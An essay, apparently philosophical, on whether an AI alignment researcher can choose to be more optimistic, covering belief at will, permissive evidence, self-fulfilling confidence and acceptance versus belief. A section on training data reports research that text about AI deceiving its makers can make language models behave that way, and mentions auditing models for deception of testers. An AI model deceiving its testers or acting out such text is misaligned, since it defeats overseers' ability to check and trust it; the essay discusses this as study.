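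Suppose you and another man have attended the whole of Jones's murder trial. While the jury is out, a friend asks what you both think. You say that Jones did it, and the other man says he isn't sure. After talking it over, you agree that both attitudes are reasonable on the evidence. He now feels no compulsion either way. A cautious person would go on suspending judgement to avoid believing something false, but he is intellectually courageous and would rather take the chance of believing something true. He decides to believe that Jones did it, and does so by thinking, "Okay, Jones did it."

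His argument has two premises. The first is that he judged at will that Jones is guilty, because he decided to make the judgement and his intention directly caused it. The second is that the judgement was a belief. If both are true, he believed something at will.

The second premise is more doubtful. Roeber takes it from Timothy Williamson, who regards a judgement as a belief in its active form, the mental counterpart of an assertion. Nishi Shah and David Velleman think a judgement can at most cause a belief, which exists only if what one has affirmed "sticks in the mind". Matthew Boyle thinks judgements express beliefs people already have. Roeber prefers Williamson's view but admits he isn't convinced it is true. He claims only that involuntarists need to refute it and have not done so.

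Roeber deals well with the older objections. Hieronymi's argument doesn't apply to him, because he judges Jones guilty on the evidence and not to win a prize. Feldman's failure with the Rochester snow doesn't count against him either. When a claim is exactly as probable as its negation, most epistemologists think the evidence favours suspending judgement, so Feldman was not in an equipollent case. Roeber, by contrast, finds Jones's guilt considerably more plausible than her innocence.

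Alston discussed cases between the obvious and the evenly balanced, and thought that in these cases belief automatically follows whichever view seems most likely. Roeber replies that this is false of him, because he finds one theory of knowledge more plausible than its competitors but believes none of them. He also points out that "I can do it, so somebody can" is a valid argument, while "I can't do it, so nobody can" is a hasty generalisation. The logic is right, but an involuntarist will dispute that Roeber believed anything at will. If someone thinks the words "Jones did it" and a moment later is no more inclined to expect a guilty verdict, or to cross the street when Jones is released, they have not obviously come to believe that Jones did it.

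Roeber considers the objection that many judgements are too brief to function as beliefs. He answers with the example of a soldier who realises that he has stepped on a landmine just as it kills him. The soldier believed it, though only for an instant. Roeber adds that most beliefs are short-lived, such as a teacher's belief about a new student's name, which he forgets when the next student speaks.

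This is a fair defence of the possibility of believing at will, which is all Roeber set out to show, but it offers little to someone who wants optimism for its effects. If the researcher's new confidence lasts only as long as it takes her to affirm it, she will be back at 0.2 before she has set up the experiment. She needs the confidence to last, and Shah and Velleman call the way people achieve this "ineffable".

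### What someone at 0.2 could choose

Even if Roeber is right and beliefs formed this way can last, his view allows a choice only between believing a claim and suspending judgement on it, and only when the claim seems likely enough that one might rationally believe it. The researcher gives alignment a 0.2 chance of success, so she can no more choose to believe outright that it will succeed than she could choose to believe Jones guilty if four-fifths of the evidence pointed to the butler. A colleague who gives it a 0.9 chance might be able to choose outright belief, but he is already hopeful.

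If her credence that researchers will solve alignment in time is 0.2, she might be tempted to believe that they won't, which she thinks 0.8 probable. If she thought her evidence supported believing this and suspending judgement equally well, and felt no compulsion either way, she could decline to believe it. But her credence could stay at 0.2 whichever she chose. Someone who spends afternoons dreading a four-in-five chance of disaster may not get much comfort from suspending judgement about it.

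The view that optimism can be chosen could mean more to a colleague who has believed for years that alignment is hopeless. Brian Weatherson, who defends a broader voluntarism, tells a story about Mark, a football supporter whose team, Geelong, is eight goals down with fifteen minutes left. Mark refuses to go to the cinema in case Geelong recovers. When his roommate teases him, he sees that a recovery is unrealistic and comes to believe that Geelong will lose. Earlier that day, Mark had seen a carton in the fridge and believed there was orange juice in it. It was empty, and he blamed himself because he should have considered that possibility in a student house. Weatherson counts both beliefs as voluntary because Mark could have taken a possibility more or less seriously.

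The pessimistic colleague could try the same thing in reverse. He might ask whether he has ever seriously considered that AI systems could do much of the alignment research themselves. If he hasn't, considering it might move him from belief in failure to suspended judgement. Danny Frederick goes further, holding that people can do this with any belief they are aware of, because no evidence is ever decisive. An involuntarist can reply that the colleague chose only what to think about, and that his change of mind followed whether he wanted it or not. In this report's terms, that is indirect control, though Weatherson cares less than most about the distinction between direct and indirect control. People can also abuse this method by raising doubts only about claims they dislike.

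### Is alignment a permissive case?

The researcher wants a higher credence, so she needs her evidence to allow more than one. She might think the debate proves that it does. In the online post *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* and the discussion beneath it, some people draw hopeful conclusions and others gloomy ones from much the same developments.

The post argues that the casual case for optimism, that Anthropic's model Claude is nice and can do some moral philosophy, does not address the fear that further training on long tasks will produce systems that pursue the wrong goals. It argues that the limits of current models are a better reason for hope. These models are very capable in some respects but could not seize power if they tried. If AI develops slowly enough, the first systems to transform the economy may be, in many ways, "really dumb", and people might use them to work on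 alignment before more dangerous ones arrive.

Commenters accepted much of this description but drew different conclusions. One noted that current AI is bad at long-range planning, but said companies have a tremendous incentive to fix this and might do so within two to five years. Another said that most of the risk comes from the superintelligent systems that will follow a few years after the first transformative ones. A third thought that most alignment research so far had helped the people making AI more capable about as much as it had helped alignment researchers, so more of it, even with AI labour, would not obviously improve the odds.

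Estimates of the risk vary too. One participant called a 50% chance of doom "totally reasonable", and another put it at about 60%. Pope and Belrose's estimate of 1% for extinction is far lower, and differences in definition probably don't explain the whole gap.

Such disagreement doesn't show that alignment is a permissive case. Some of these people may have reasoned badly. They may also have different evidence, in which case each might hold the only credence their own evidence allows.

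Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, discusses Alvin Goldman's explanation that reasonable people can disagree because they rarely share all their evidence, since each has a lifetime of other experience. Her example, borrowed from Gideon Rosen, is the dispute among palaeontologists about what killed the dinosaurs. She finds the explanation implausible in this case because the palaeontologists get their relevant evidence from the same books and papers. If "relevant evidence" included everything else they have seen, she says, we would lose our reason for trusting a palaeontologist over a philosopher, who may have more of this other evidence, such as from shopping at more grocery stores in Ohio.

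Goldman's explanation is more plausible for alignment than for dinosaurs. Fossils are kept in museums and described in journals, but much of the evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it. An outsider may have been calmer than Leike in early 2025 because she hadn't seen the results that alarmed him, not because she weighed the same evidence differently.

However, private evidence can't explain all of the disagreement. The commenters on the forum were mostly arguing about public developments, and they seem to have differed over method. One of them described researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as having a "security mindset", meaning that they tried to think in advance of everything that could go wrong. People who reason this way will treat a well-behaved model as one that has not yet encountered the situation in which it fails. Others expect the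 trend to continue unless there is a reason for it to stop. Both sides can find support in the record described earlier, which includes improving audits as well as serious incidents.

Perhaps both methods are rational. No known rule of reasoning settles how much we can infer from the behaviour of today's models about the behaviour of systems more capable than people. Schoenfield argues that anyone who thinks evidence always permits only one attitude must hold that there is an exact number of black ravens, say 28, that one has to see before believing that all ravens are black. She finds it hard to see how the ability to reason well could reveal such a number. It is just as hard to see what would make 0.2 the right credence in alignment and 0.21 the wrong one. This is a good argument for some latitude in our credences, but it doesn't establish whether that latitude is a hundredth or a third.

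Suppose the same evidence leaves enough room that a trend-follower with a credence of 0.5 and a security-minded researcher with a credence of 0.2 are both rational. It still doesn't follow that either may adopt the other's credence. Each weighs the evidence in a way she thinks is sound, and the trend-follower's way may allow only 0.5 while the researcher's allows only 0.2. The researcher has a choice only if the evidence, as she weighs it, allows more than one credence, and disagreement among experts can't show her that it does.

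### From 0.2 to 0.5

On the most favourable assumption, her evidence, weighed her way, allows any credence from 0.2 to 0.5. She could then move to 0.5 without being irrational, which would raise her odds from 1:4 to 1:1. That is a fourfold increase, but she had hoped for a sixfold one. She could not go on to 0.6, because she would know it was outside the range. Even here, she can't simply adopt the credence at which she thinks she would work best.

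She also needs a way to get to 0.5. Following Roeber's method, she could think to herself, "It's about even", and mean this as her answer to how likely success is. She would say 0.5 rather than 0.2 because she works better at 0.5. Hieronymi would say that this reason still doesn't answer the question. But the evidence allows any number in the range, so the practical reason would only select among acceptable answers. Conor McHugh argues that considerations other than evidence can motivate a belief when the evidence permits it without compelling it. If that is also true of credences, the researcher's wish to work better could legitimately help motivate her credence of 0.5.

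The assumption has other advantages for her. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Belief and Evidence*, Schultheis (2018) finds two arguments in Williams's essay and thinks that neither rules out every case of believing at will. One is about looking back on a chosen belief, and it leaves open cases that the believer recognises as permissive. When the researcher remembers on Tuesday that she picked 0.5 on Monday because it would help her work, she also thinks that her evidence allows 0.5, so she need not conclude from the memory that the number has nothing to do with the truth.

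But the same thesis contains an argument that should keep her away from 0.5. In its example, a juror named Matt has evidence about whether Jones is guilty that supposedly allows any credence from 0.3 to 0.7. Matt can't tell exactly where the range ends, just as he can't tell the exact height of a distant tree by looking at it. He can be sure that 0.5 is allowed, but not that 0.3 is. Schultheis argues that if Matt is certain one credence is rational and uncertain about another, it is irrational for him to adopt the second, since he would be taking a risk when he knows of a safer option.

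On this argument, if the true range is 0.2 to 0.5, the researcher should think that its upper end is roughly 0.5. For simplicity, suppose it might be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Choosing 0.4 is allowed in all three cases, but choosing 0.5 is not allowed if the upper end is 0.4. She should therefore not choose 0.5, because 0.4 is at least as safe in every case and safer in one.

The same argument applies to the bottom of the range. If the lower end might be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, then 0.3 is safer than the 0.2 she started with, so she should move up to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4. If she wanted a practical reason for optimism, this gives her an epistemic one instead, because it doesn't depend on how her afternoons go.

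Schultheis uses the argument to reject permissive cases in general, not to draw this conclusion. If credences at the edge of a range are always irrational, permissivists were wrong to say that every credence in the range is rational. The argument requires a wide range, because when the range is so narrow that the person can't be sure that any given number in it is rational, no number is safer than the rest. It also fails against the extreme view that almost any consistent set of credences is rational, since the range then has no edge, but few people would want to defend optimism about alignment on that ground.

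The researcher described at the start thinks that her evidence supports about 0.2, not anything from 0.2 to 0.5. To use her supposed freedom, she would first have to change her mind about that. Sylvan (2016), in *The illusion of discretion*, argues that sufficient but inconclusive evidence does not permit both belief and suspension in the way voluntarists need, and that more plausible kinds of permissiveness would not help them. He concludes that if people can directly control their beliefs without irrationality, it is not because rationality gives them options. Roeber replies that this would at most make chosen beliefs irrational, not impossible, and he doubts that it would even make them irrational. If the evidence required him to believe that Jones did it, then by choosing to believe it he would have done what was rationally required, and his mistake would have been to hesitate earlier.

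So a choice may require only that the chooser *think* her evidence leaves room. This strengthens Roeber's case that belief at will is possible, but it also makes the advice to believe at will more worrying. A researcher who would like to be at 0.5 has a motive to decide that her evidence permits it. The encyclopedia also mentions an argument that nobody can know when they are in a permissive case. If that is right, she has no good way to check whether her evidence really leaves room.

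### The pill

Roger White, who thinks that evidence never permits more than one attitude, has an objection to permissive cases that is especially awkward for people who want to choose. In Schoenfield's account, he supposes that some evidence allows you to believe either a claim or its negation. You can study the evidence and reach your own conclusion, or you can take one of two pills at random, one of which will make you believe the claim and the other its negation. If both beliefs are rational, you are certain to end up with a rational belief either way, so there seems to be no reason to study the evidence.

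In the researcher's case, one pill would produce a credence of 0.2 and the other a credence of 0.5. If both credences are reasonable, she might as well take a pill instead of spending a week reading audit scores. Almost nobody would accept this about a question as serious as alignment, and White concludes that something is wrong with the idea that both are reasonable.

Schoenfield replies that people have different epistemic standards. A person's standards are her way of getting from evidence to attitudes, which she trusts to make her confident in truths and not in falsehoods. One person may favour simple explanations where another favours more ambitious ones. More than one set of standards can be rational, so two people can rationally disagree on the same evidence when each follows her own standards, without any single set supporting both views.

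This explains what is wrong with the pills. If a pill changes the researcher's credence but not her standards, she may end up with a credence that conflicts with her own way of weighing the evidence, which she trusts. She therefore expects to do better by reading the scores. If a pill changes her standards too, she will feel no conflict afterwards, but today she doesn't think the new standards would serve her as well as the ones she has. If she cares only about the truth, she will refuse both pills.

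White might ask what reason a person has for trusting her own standards over others that she admits are rational. Schoenfield says there is no reason independent of those standards. But a person who thinks that only one set of standards is rational is in the same position, because she can't show that hers is the rational set without relying on it.

I think this is a good answer to White, but it removes the choice the voluntarist wanted. Schoenfield describes a person's standards as a function from bodies of evidence to attitudes, and a function gives one output for each input. Given the researcher's evidence, her standards yield 0.2. A colleague with different standards may rationally arrive at 0.5, but she can't adopt his answer even if she admires his reasoning. On this view, the same evidence can permit different attitudes in different people while leaving each person nothing to choose.

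In the courtroom example, Roeber's intellectual courage led him to believe that Jones did it. If courage is part of his standards, a critic can say that the evidence and those standards together already favoured belief, and that he made no choice beyond the sort Steup has in mind. If it isn't, something other than the evidence and his standards settled what he believed, and it is hard to see why a random pill would have done worse. Roeber could fairly answer that decisions usually come from character, and that a brave woman who jumps into a river to save a child has still decided to jump. But the researcher already has the credence that her character and evidence produce, and she wants a different one.

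The researcher's standards may not determine a single number. She described her evidence as supporting *about* 0.2, and some philosophers think that a person's confidence can be imprecise, spread over an interval. Schultheis thinks that Williams's second argument, which rests on the idea that belief aims at truth, leaves room for believing at will when credences are imprecise. If her confidence spans 0.15 to 0.25, she may be free to settle on 0.25, but that would raise her odds only from 1:4 to 1:3. An interval from 0.2 to 0.6 would give her the optimism she wants, but someone that unsure doesn't have a credence of 0.2 to begin with.

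She could also try to change her standards for weighing evidence. Schoenfield's reason for refusing the second pill applies to people concerned with the truth about the claim, but the researcher also wants to get her work done. She might therefore want the pill even if she expects it to make her a worse judge of AI systems. Like the standards-changing pill Vermaire imagined, it does not exist, but people do come to weigh evidence differently after years in another school or laboratory.

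Schoenfield is lenient about such changes. Someone who grew up in a religious community may learn that she finds the arguments for God convincing only because of her upbringing. Schoenfield argues that she need not become less confident if the evidence allows more than one rational answer and the community gave her rational standards. But if an evil scientist tosses a coin to decide which conclusion will seem to her well argued, she should become much less confident, because she has reason to fear that her belief is irrational as well as false.

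A researcher who arrived at 0.5 after some years among trend-followers might appeal to the first case in her defense. That defense is weaker if she joined them in order to reach 0.5 and would have kept changing laboratories until the arguments for it looked good. She would then have known in advance which conclusion would convince her, whatever the audit scores were.

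## The view that optimism can be chosen because it helps make itself true

The American philosopher and psychologist William James argued that faith in a fact can sometimes help create the fact. He imagined climbing in the Alps and getting stuck where the only way out is a terrible leap. He has never made such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can. If he trusts himself, his confidence steadies his feet and he gets across, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, jumps in despair and falls. The example appears in "The Sentiment of Rationality", an essay he included in *The Will to Believe* (1897).

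Suppose the climber succeeds eight times in ten when he is confident and three times in ten when he is afraid. (These numbers are invented, as are all those below about climbers, researchers and their field.) A credence of 0.8 is then accurate if he is confident, and 0.3 if he is afraid. By contrast, whether Jones committed the murder was fixed before anyone formed a belief about it.

The researcher at 0.2 might argue similarly that she has no evidence for 0.6 today, but that if she became more optimistic she would work better, and the evidence would follow. But James's example doesn't show how she could become more optimistic. Confidence would help the man on the ledge, and would even be accurate once he had it, but he may still be unable to stop being afraid. Two recent philosophers have designed cleaner examples in which they think a person could choose what to believe.

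### Ten dollars and two numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Rik Peels in which a scientist, Dr Transparent, has developed a perfectly reliable way of reading minds. He promises you $10 if, within a minute, you come to believe that you will receive $10. If you believe that you won't receive it, you won't. You know all this and trust him completely. Peels also offers a version without mind reading, in which a trusting friend pays you if you sincerely tell her that you have formed the belief.

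In Andrew Reisner's example, a similar machine is connected to a display. Alice forms a belief about which number will appear, and the machine calculates the number from her belief. If she expects a number *n* that is zero or more, the display shows *n*/2 + 1. If she expects a negative number, it shows *n*/2 − 1. Suppose she expects 10. The display will show 6, so if she knows the rule she can't go on expecting 10. But if she switches to 6, the display will show 4. Only 2 and −2 are stable, because the display then shows the number she expects. Reisner says that she could leap from one to the other and would have knowledge either way.

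Arguments against believing at will mostly assume that a chosen belief has no connection with the truth. Suppose the researcher visits Dr Transparent, decides to believe that she will get $10, and a moment later remembers deciding. Williams argued that people cannot keep a belief they remember choosing, but here the memory is evidence that the money is coming. Scott-Kakures objected that believing at will would require someone to adopt a belief that violated her own standards. Peels answers that this belief doesn't violate the researcher's standards, since she knows that her evidence would support it if she held it. Hieronymi objected that the benefits of a belief don't bear on whether it is true, but in the laboratory the benefits can lead the researcher to believe, and believing brings the money.

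Peels also argues that his example differs from flipping a light switch. A person who flips a switch changes her evidence, and her belief follows automatically. Dr Transparent's visitor has the same evidence throughout, and given that evidence she can believe either that she will get the money or that she won't. Peels lists eight conditions that philosophers have placed on believing at will and claims that his example meets seven, including that the believer acts directly, intentionally and at least partly for practical reasons. He rejects the eighth, that she must form the belief without regard to its truth.

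In *Intending, believing, and supposing at will*, Joshua Shepherd accepts that Peels has found very special circumstances in which believing at will is conceptually possible. But Shepherd finds no good reason to think that people like us ever do it. He thinks we often suppose things at will instead.

### Having a true belief and having an answer

Gregory Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, a dissertation that Hieronymi supervised, argues that even in these examples the chooser has no way to choose. In his example, an eccentric millionaire will give you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. When you ask yourself whether you will be one, the answer depends on whether you will believe it, which depends on how you answer that same question. This is circular, so your evidence never settles the question.

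David Velleman argued in 1989 that people are free to expect whatever they want when expecting it would make it true. He said that rules of evidence exist to help us reach the truth, so there is no point in a rule that forbids a belief that would be true if we formed it.

Antill replies that Velleman conflates two aims, acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. Usually they can't be separated. To be sure you would be right in believing that the solar system has eight planets, you have to find out whether it does. But in the millionaire's case, you can be sure that whatever you believe will be true without knowing whether you will be rich.

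Choosing a drink is different, because lemonade and iced tea can both quench a thirst. Becoming a millionaire and not becoming one can't both happen, so any reason good enough for believing one would have to count against the other. The millionaire's promise supports both equally, so it isn't a good enough reason to believe either. Antill adds in *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018) that Velleman's freedom is much more radical than letting people with different standards reach different conclusions, because it would let one person, following one rule in one situation, either believe or disbelieve the same claim.

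People can pick between equally good options, as when someone at a fork takes one of two paths that both lead home. Antill thinks this doesn't show that they can choose a belief for its benefits, because to pick in this sense is to settle a matter without any further reason. Someone who picked the belief that she will be rich would not be believing it because she wanted the money, which is what choosing a belief for its benefits requires. And if she could give herself the belief by an act of will, she would have avoided answering the question of whether she will be rich.

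In *“Believing at will is possible”–or is it?*, Cormick and Edelsztein (2023) doubt that this defeats Peels. He never claimed to have evidence that both outcomes will happen, only that either belief is safe, and they are willing to grant that this justifies forming one. Their own objection is about the moment when the belief is supposed to begin. Before the visitor decides, she believes neither that she will get $10 nor that she won't. At the next moment she supposedly believes that she will. Only after that can she notice her new belief and take it as evidence that the money is coming. Peels insists that her evidence doesn't change between the first two moments. But then, they argue, the world looks the same to her at both, so there is no reason to say she has started to believe anything. She may be repeating "I'll get $10" in her head, but that isn't belief. If the machine responded to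 repetition alone, she would come to believe she was getting the money only afterwards, and indirectly, as she does with a light switch.

Peels could reply that the world looks different to her, because a moment ago she expected nothing and now she expects $10. Cormick and Edelsztein assume that people can believe a claim only if they think their evidence for it is better than their evidence against it, and Peels doesn't have to accept this. But he hasn't explained how a decision could produce the expectation. The climber had the same difficulty, since knowing that confidence would justify itself didn't make him confident.

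Antill denies that anyone can choose a belief for its benefits, but he thinks that when a belief is self-fulfilling, people ought to believe whatever would be best if true. He distinguishes pragmatic reasons, which show that it would be good to have a belief, from optimistic reasons, which show that it would be good if the belief were true. A diner works out what she will have for dinner by considering which dish she would like and ordering it, not by predicting what she will eat. On Antill's view, the millionaire's offer similarly puts being rich within your control, so you can work out whether you will be rich by deciding to be, on the grounds that you could then travel or help your family. He admits that he has no decisive argument for seeing it that way.

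The researcher's "I would work better at 0.6" is a pragmatic reason, so Antill would reject it. "People would be safe" is an optimistic reason, and he would let her use it if she controlled whether alignment succeeded, but she doesn't. His proposal also covers only beliefs that are enough to make themselves true, not those that merely improve the odds. A tennis player's confidence might be enough if the player were barely outmatched. Antill notes that philosophers can pose the same puzzle about credences, but that in many real cases it is unclear whether, and how much, a belief makes the outcome more probable.

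### When a field's confidence affects its chances

Optimism about alignment could improve the odds of success by leading people to do more and better work. Students might join a field they expect to succeed, funders might pay for it, and researchers might attempt experiments they had put off. Optimism could also do harm, because confident people may leave the field, as Garriga-Alonso did, or test their systems less carefully.

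Let *c* be the field's shared confidence that alignment will be solved in time, and let *f*(*c*) be the real chance of success, given the effort that this confidence produces. If the field's confidence is 0.5 and the real chance is 0.3, the field is overconfident, and members who understand the situation will lower their estimates. The field's confidence is accurate and stable only if *c* = *f*(*c*), just as Alice's expectation is stable only at 2 or −2. Nobody knows what *f* looks like for alignment, so the following three versions are illustrations.

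| How confidence affects the chance | Stable confidence | Real chance if everyone is at 0.2 | Real chance if everyone is at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps steadily: *f*(*c*) = 0.2 + 0.3*c* | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| It matters at a threshold: *f*(*c*) = 0.1 below *c* = 0.4, and 0.6 from there up | 0.1 or 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| It breeds carelessness: *f*(*c*) = 0.5 − 0.3*c* | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

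In the first version, confidence does help, but there is nothing to choose because only one level of confidence matches the chance of success it produces. Setting *c* = 0.2 + 0.3*c* gives 0.7*c* = 0.2, so *c* is about 0.29. A field that starts at 0.2 and understands its own effect on the outcome will see that its chance is 0.26. If everyone moves to 0.26, the chance becomes 0.278, and further adjustments bring it to about 0.29. The field becomes more optimistic, but only by working out its chances correctly.

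Suppose everyone in that field somehow came to estimate their chance of success at 0.6 instead. Their actual chance would be 0.38, which is higher than any accurate estimate could have made it. They would be wrong but better off for it, much as Musk recommended. They could keep this benefit only by staying wrong, because once they noticed that their chance was 0.38 and adjusted their estimate, the chance would fall to about 0.31, and then towards 0.29 as they kept adjusting.

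Voluntarists need the second version. In it, a field whose confidence in success is 0.1 is right to be pessimistic, since people who expect failure do too little to prevent it, but the same field would also be right to be optimistic at 0.6. If its members could decide together, Antill's diner would be a fair model for them, and they should choose 0.6. But members of real fields don't decide together, so each would have to expect the others to become more optimistic, and until they do, the evidence supports 0.1. This version also requires morale to make an enormous difference at a single point. That might happen if a large funder were waiting for a sign of confidence. But enthusiasm can't change the technical facts that partly determine whether a training method that works on today's models will still work on systems more capable than people.

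In the third version, optimism undermines itself. Setting *c* equal to 0.5 − 0.3*c* gives a single stable value of about 0.38. If the field's confidence is 0.2, the real chance is 0.44, because worried members check their work more carefully. If they all became as hopeful as the researcher wants to be, the chance would fall to 0.32. Someone who recommends optimism because it keeps people working assumes that *f* rises with confidence, but it could plausibly fall instead. It might also rise at first and then fall, if some confidence moves people from despair to effort and more makes them complacent.

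### One researcher's share

The researcher can change only her own credence. Suppose the field has 1,000 members and its confidence is the average of their credences. If she raises hers from 0.2 to 0.6, the average rises by 0.0004. In the first version, where each increase in confidence raises the chance of success by three-tenths as much, that chance rises by 0.00012, or about one in 8,000. Her optimism would help make itself true, but too little to justify raising her credence by 0.4.

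With a threshold, her optimism would usually have no effect. If everyone else is at 0.1 and she moves from 0.1 to 0.6, the average becomes 0.1005 and the chance stays at 0.1. She is then overconfident, though 0.6 could have been right if the whole field had moved to it. Her move would matter only if the average were already within 0.0005 of the threshold.

The head of a large laboratory has more influence. If her confidence made up a twentieth of the field's average, moving it from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise that average by 0.02, and the chance of success in the first version by 0.006. But her staff can't read her mind as Dr Transparent could. They respond to what she says and which projects she funds, and she could say and fund the same things if her confidence stayed at 0.2.

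The researcher's beliefs about her own work are closer to the case of James's climber. Suppose she has a 0.7 chance of finishing a difficult experiment this month if she expects to finish it, and a 0.3 chance if she doesn't. Her confidence affects her effort, which largely determines the result, so either estimate could be accurate if she held it. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about alignment, rejects self-fulfilling prophecy as a method.) Confidence about the experiment might be all the optimism she needs to get through her afternoons, but she could have it while still giving alignment a 0.2 chance of success.

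### Writing that becomes training data

What people write about AI may also affect alignment without changing anyone's morale. Language models learn from text that includes stories about machines that rebel and essays arguing that an advanced AI would deceive its makers. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025) that a model trained on such text might come to behave as it describes. Among other remedies, he suggested filtering this text out of the training data and giving more weight to text about well-behaved AI.

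Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much text about aligned or misaligned AI the models saw during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

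This is good evidence that descriptions of AI can influence the models that learn from them, but weaker evidence about the effect of an ordinary essay. The experimenters added many documents on one theme, whereas a single forum post is a tiny part of the text a company trains on. Their models were also far smaller than the leading ones.

Even if the effect is large, it works through what people publish, so it gives nobody a reason to change their credence. The researcher could write stories about honest, helpful machines while privately thinking alignment will probably fail. A colleague with a credence of 0.6 could publish a detailed catalogue of ways an AI might deceive its testers, because he thinks the field will succeed by studying them. If Turner is right, her stories would make better training text than his catalogue, although he is the optimist. He could still share the catalogue with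 other researchers, since a company could leave it out of the training data.

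## The view that what is chosen is an assumption or a plan

The researcher could write stories about honest machines while her credence in alignment stayed at 0.2. Perhaps people who say they have decided to be optimistic have also decided only what to assume or how to act. Alston explained some supposed cases of chosen belief this way, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Audi and several others also read such cases as acceptance or commitment. If they are right, the researcher might get much of what she wanted from a credence of 0.6 while keeping her credence at 0.2.

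### Taking something for granted

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in a 1989 article and a later book. He thought that believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true when one considers the matter, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. People can choose such a policy even though they can't choose what feels true to them. For example, a defence lawyer who suspects that her client is guilty can build her whole case on his innocence from the day he hires her.

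The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1992 that people accept claims in one context and not in another. In one of his examples, a man planning a large building project doesn't know what it will cost. To be safe, he assumes the cost will be at the top of the estimates. On that assumption he can't afford to do everything at once, so he splits the work in two. If someone offered him a bet on the final cost, he would drop the assumption and use his real estimate. Belief doesn't vary in this way. He couldn't reasonably believe the top estimate while planning and disbelieve it while betting.

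The bet shows how to tell acceptance from belief. If the researcher plans her work around alignment succeeding but still gives success a probability of 0.2 in an anonymous forecast, she has accepted that alignment will succeed without believing it.

Bratman's builder accepts a pessimistic claim because doing so is prudent, and the researcher has reason to do the same in part of her job. When she audits a model, she might assume that it is trying to deceive her, even if she thinks this unlikely. When she chooses what to work on for the next three years, she might assume that the problem has a solution. These assumptions don't conflict, because she uses each for a different purpose and her credences stay the same.

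But acceptance may not help with her dread. The lawyer can argue for her client's innocence all day and lie awake at night expecting a conviction. *Belief in Belief*, an older essay by Yudkowsky, describes another attitude that people can mistake for optimism. The phrase comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that when people find something hard to believe, they often find it much easier to believe that they ought to believe it. The researcher already thinks it would be good for her to be at 0.6. She differs from the people Yudkowsky had in mind only in admitting that she isn't there.

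### Believing in a bakery

"I believe in it" sounds warmer than "I accept it as a premise", and Anna Salamon's *Believing In* (2024) tries to explain what the warmer phrase means. Salamon helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. At an early test session, she asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". At the time she concluded that they didn't know what beliefs were. She now thinks they were describing an attitude other than prediction, which is useful and has its own rules.

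She compares a prediction to a bet on something the bet doesn't affect, and believing in something to backing a crowdfunding campaign, which helps bring the thing about. Someone who believes in the bakery she runs with friends puts her time and money into it and expects that more investment would bring good returns, though she may still think the bakery is fairly likely to fail.

On this view, practical reasons are legitimate again. The pleasantness of snow is no reason to think it will snow, but the good a bakery would do for a village is a reason to invest in it. Hieronymi's objection doesn't apply here, because the question is whether to put years of one's life into alignment research, and the good that success would do is a strong reason to do so.

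Salamon gives the example of a difficult email. She aims to finish it in three hours but expects it to take longer, say ten. It would take three hours if the printer worked, nobody rang and she found no new confusions in her thinking. Three hours is a bad forecast, because many things could delay her and almost nothing could speed her up. But she thinks it may be a better guide than the longer estimate to how long she should spend looking for a particular word.

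One later reviewer of the essay was not convinced that this is a separate attitude. He thought that believing in something was an ordinary prediction that investing in it will do good, together with a public commitment. He also saw "boring old motivated cognition" in the email example. Someone who tells herself that she will finish in three hours may be distorting her forecast to get herself to write. A more favourable reviewer described a friend who pulls off large projects because "he has delusion on his side", which suggests that in this man, at least, the commitment and the forecast are not separate.

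Salamon's evidence that people can keep a target separate from a prediction is her own experience. She spent about 20 hours playing difficult games, trying her hardest to win while knowing that she would probably lose. Eventually her effort stopped depending on her prediction. She says this was difficult partly because missing a target had felt like a blow to her ego. This is one person's report about herself, though she mentions two others who describe learning something similar. If her report is accurate, people can separate the two, but they may need practice.

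She also offers a test for telling honest commitment from deception, which is whether listeners would respond the same way if they could see exactly how the speaker came to say it. Suppose the head of a small company says that she believes in the company, and her staff work harder as a result. They would still do so if they knew she had said it because she had found a plan worth their effort, but not if they knew she had exaggerated the company's prospects to keep them from leaving. The researcher could tell a funder that she believes in her project and pass this test, provided the funder would still want to pay after learning about the 0.2.

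A commenter on *Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else*, a discussion of Salamon's idea, thought that people might have a reason to blur the distinction. In the commenter's example, some friends want to start a band and think it worth the effort if the chance of success is at least 50%. Each privately puts the chance at 70% if everyone stays and near zero if anyone leaves, but fears that someone will lose heart later. If they all say "I'm certain we'll succeed", backing out becomes embarrassing, and they may trust one another enough to begin. The commenter also noted that members who have all lost confidence may keep quiet because they think speaking up would be disloyal, and that outsiders may take the certainty at face value and invest badly. Another commenter replied that the friends could get the same band without saying anything false if they simply considered whether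 it was worth trying to hold the band together, and didn't start it if it wasn't.

In *Little Echo*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2025) described holding both attitudes at once. At a gathering in Berkeley, people sang and reflected on the theme "I don't think we're going to make it", and he agreed that humanity was not the favourite to survive advanced AI. Yet he kept thinking of the line "I believe that we will win", from an advertisement for the American men's team at the 2014 World Cup. The line is consistent with the rest of what he wrote only if it declares which side he is on rather than predicting the outcome, and he says that he acts on the grim odds. But he doesn't describe choosing the line, which came to him during the event and stayed in his head whatever the odds were.

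### A plan that feels like a prediction

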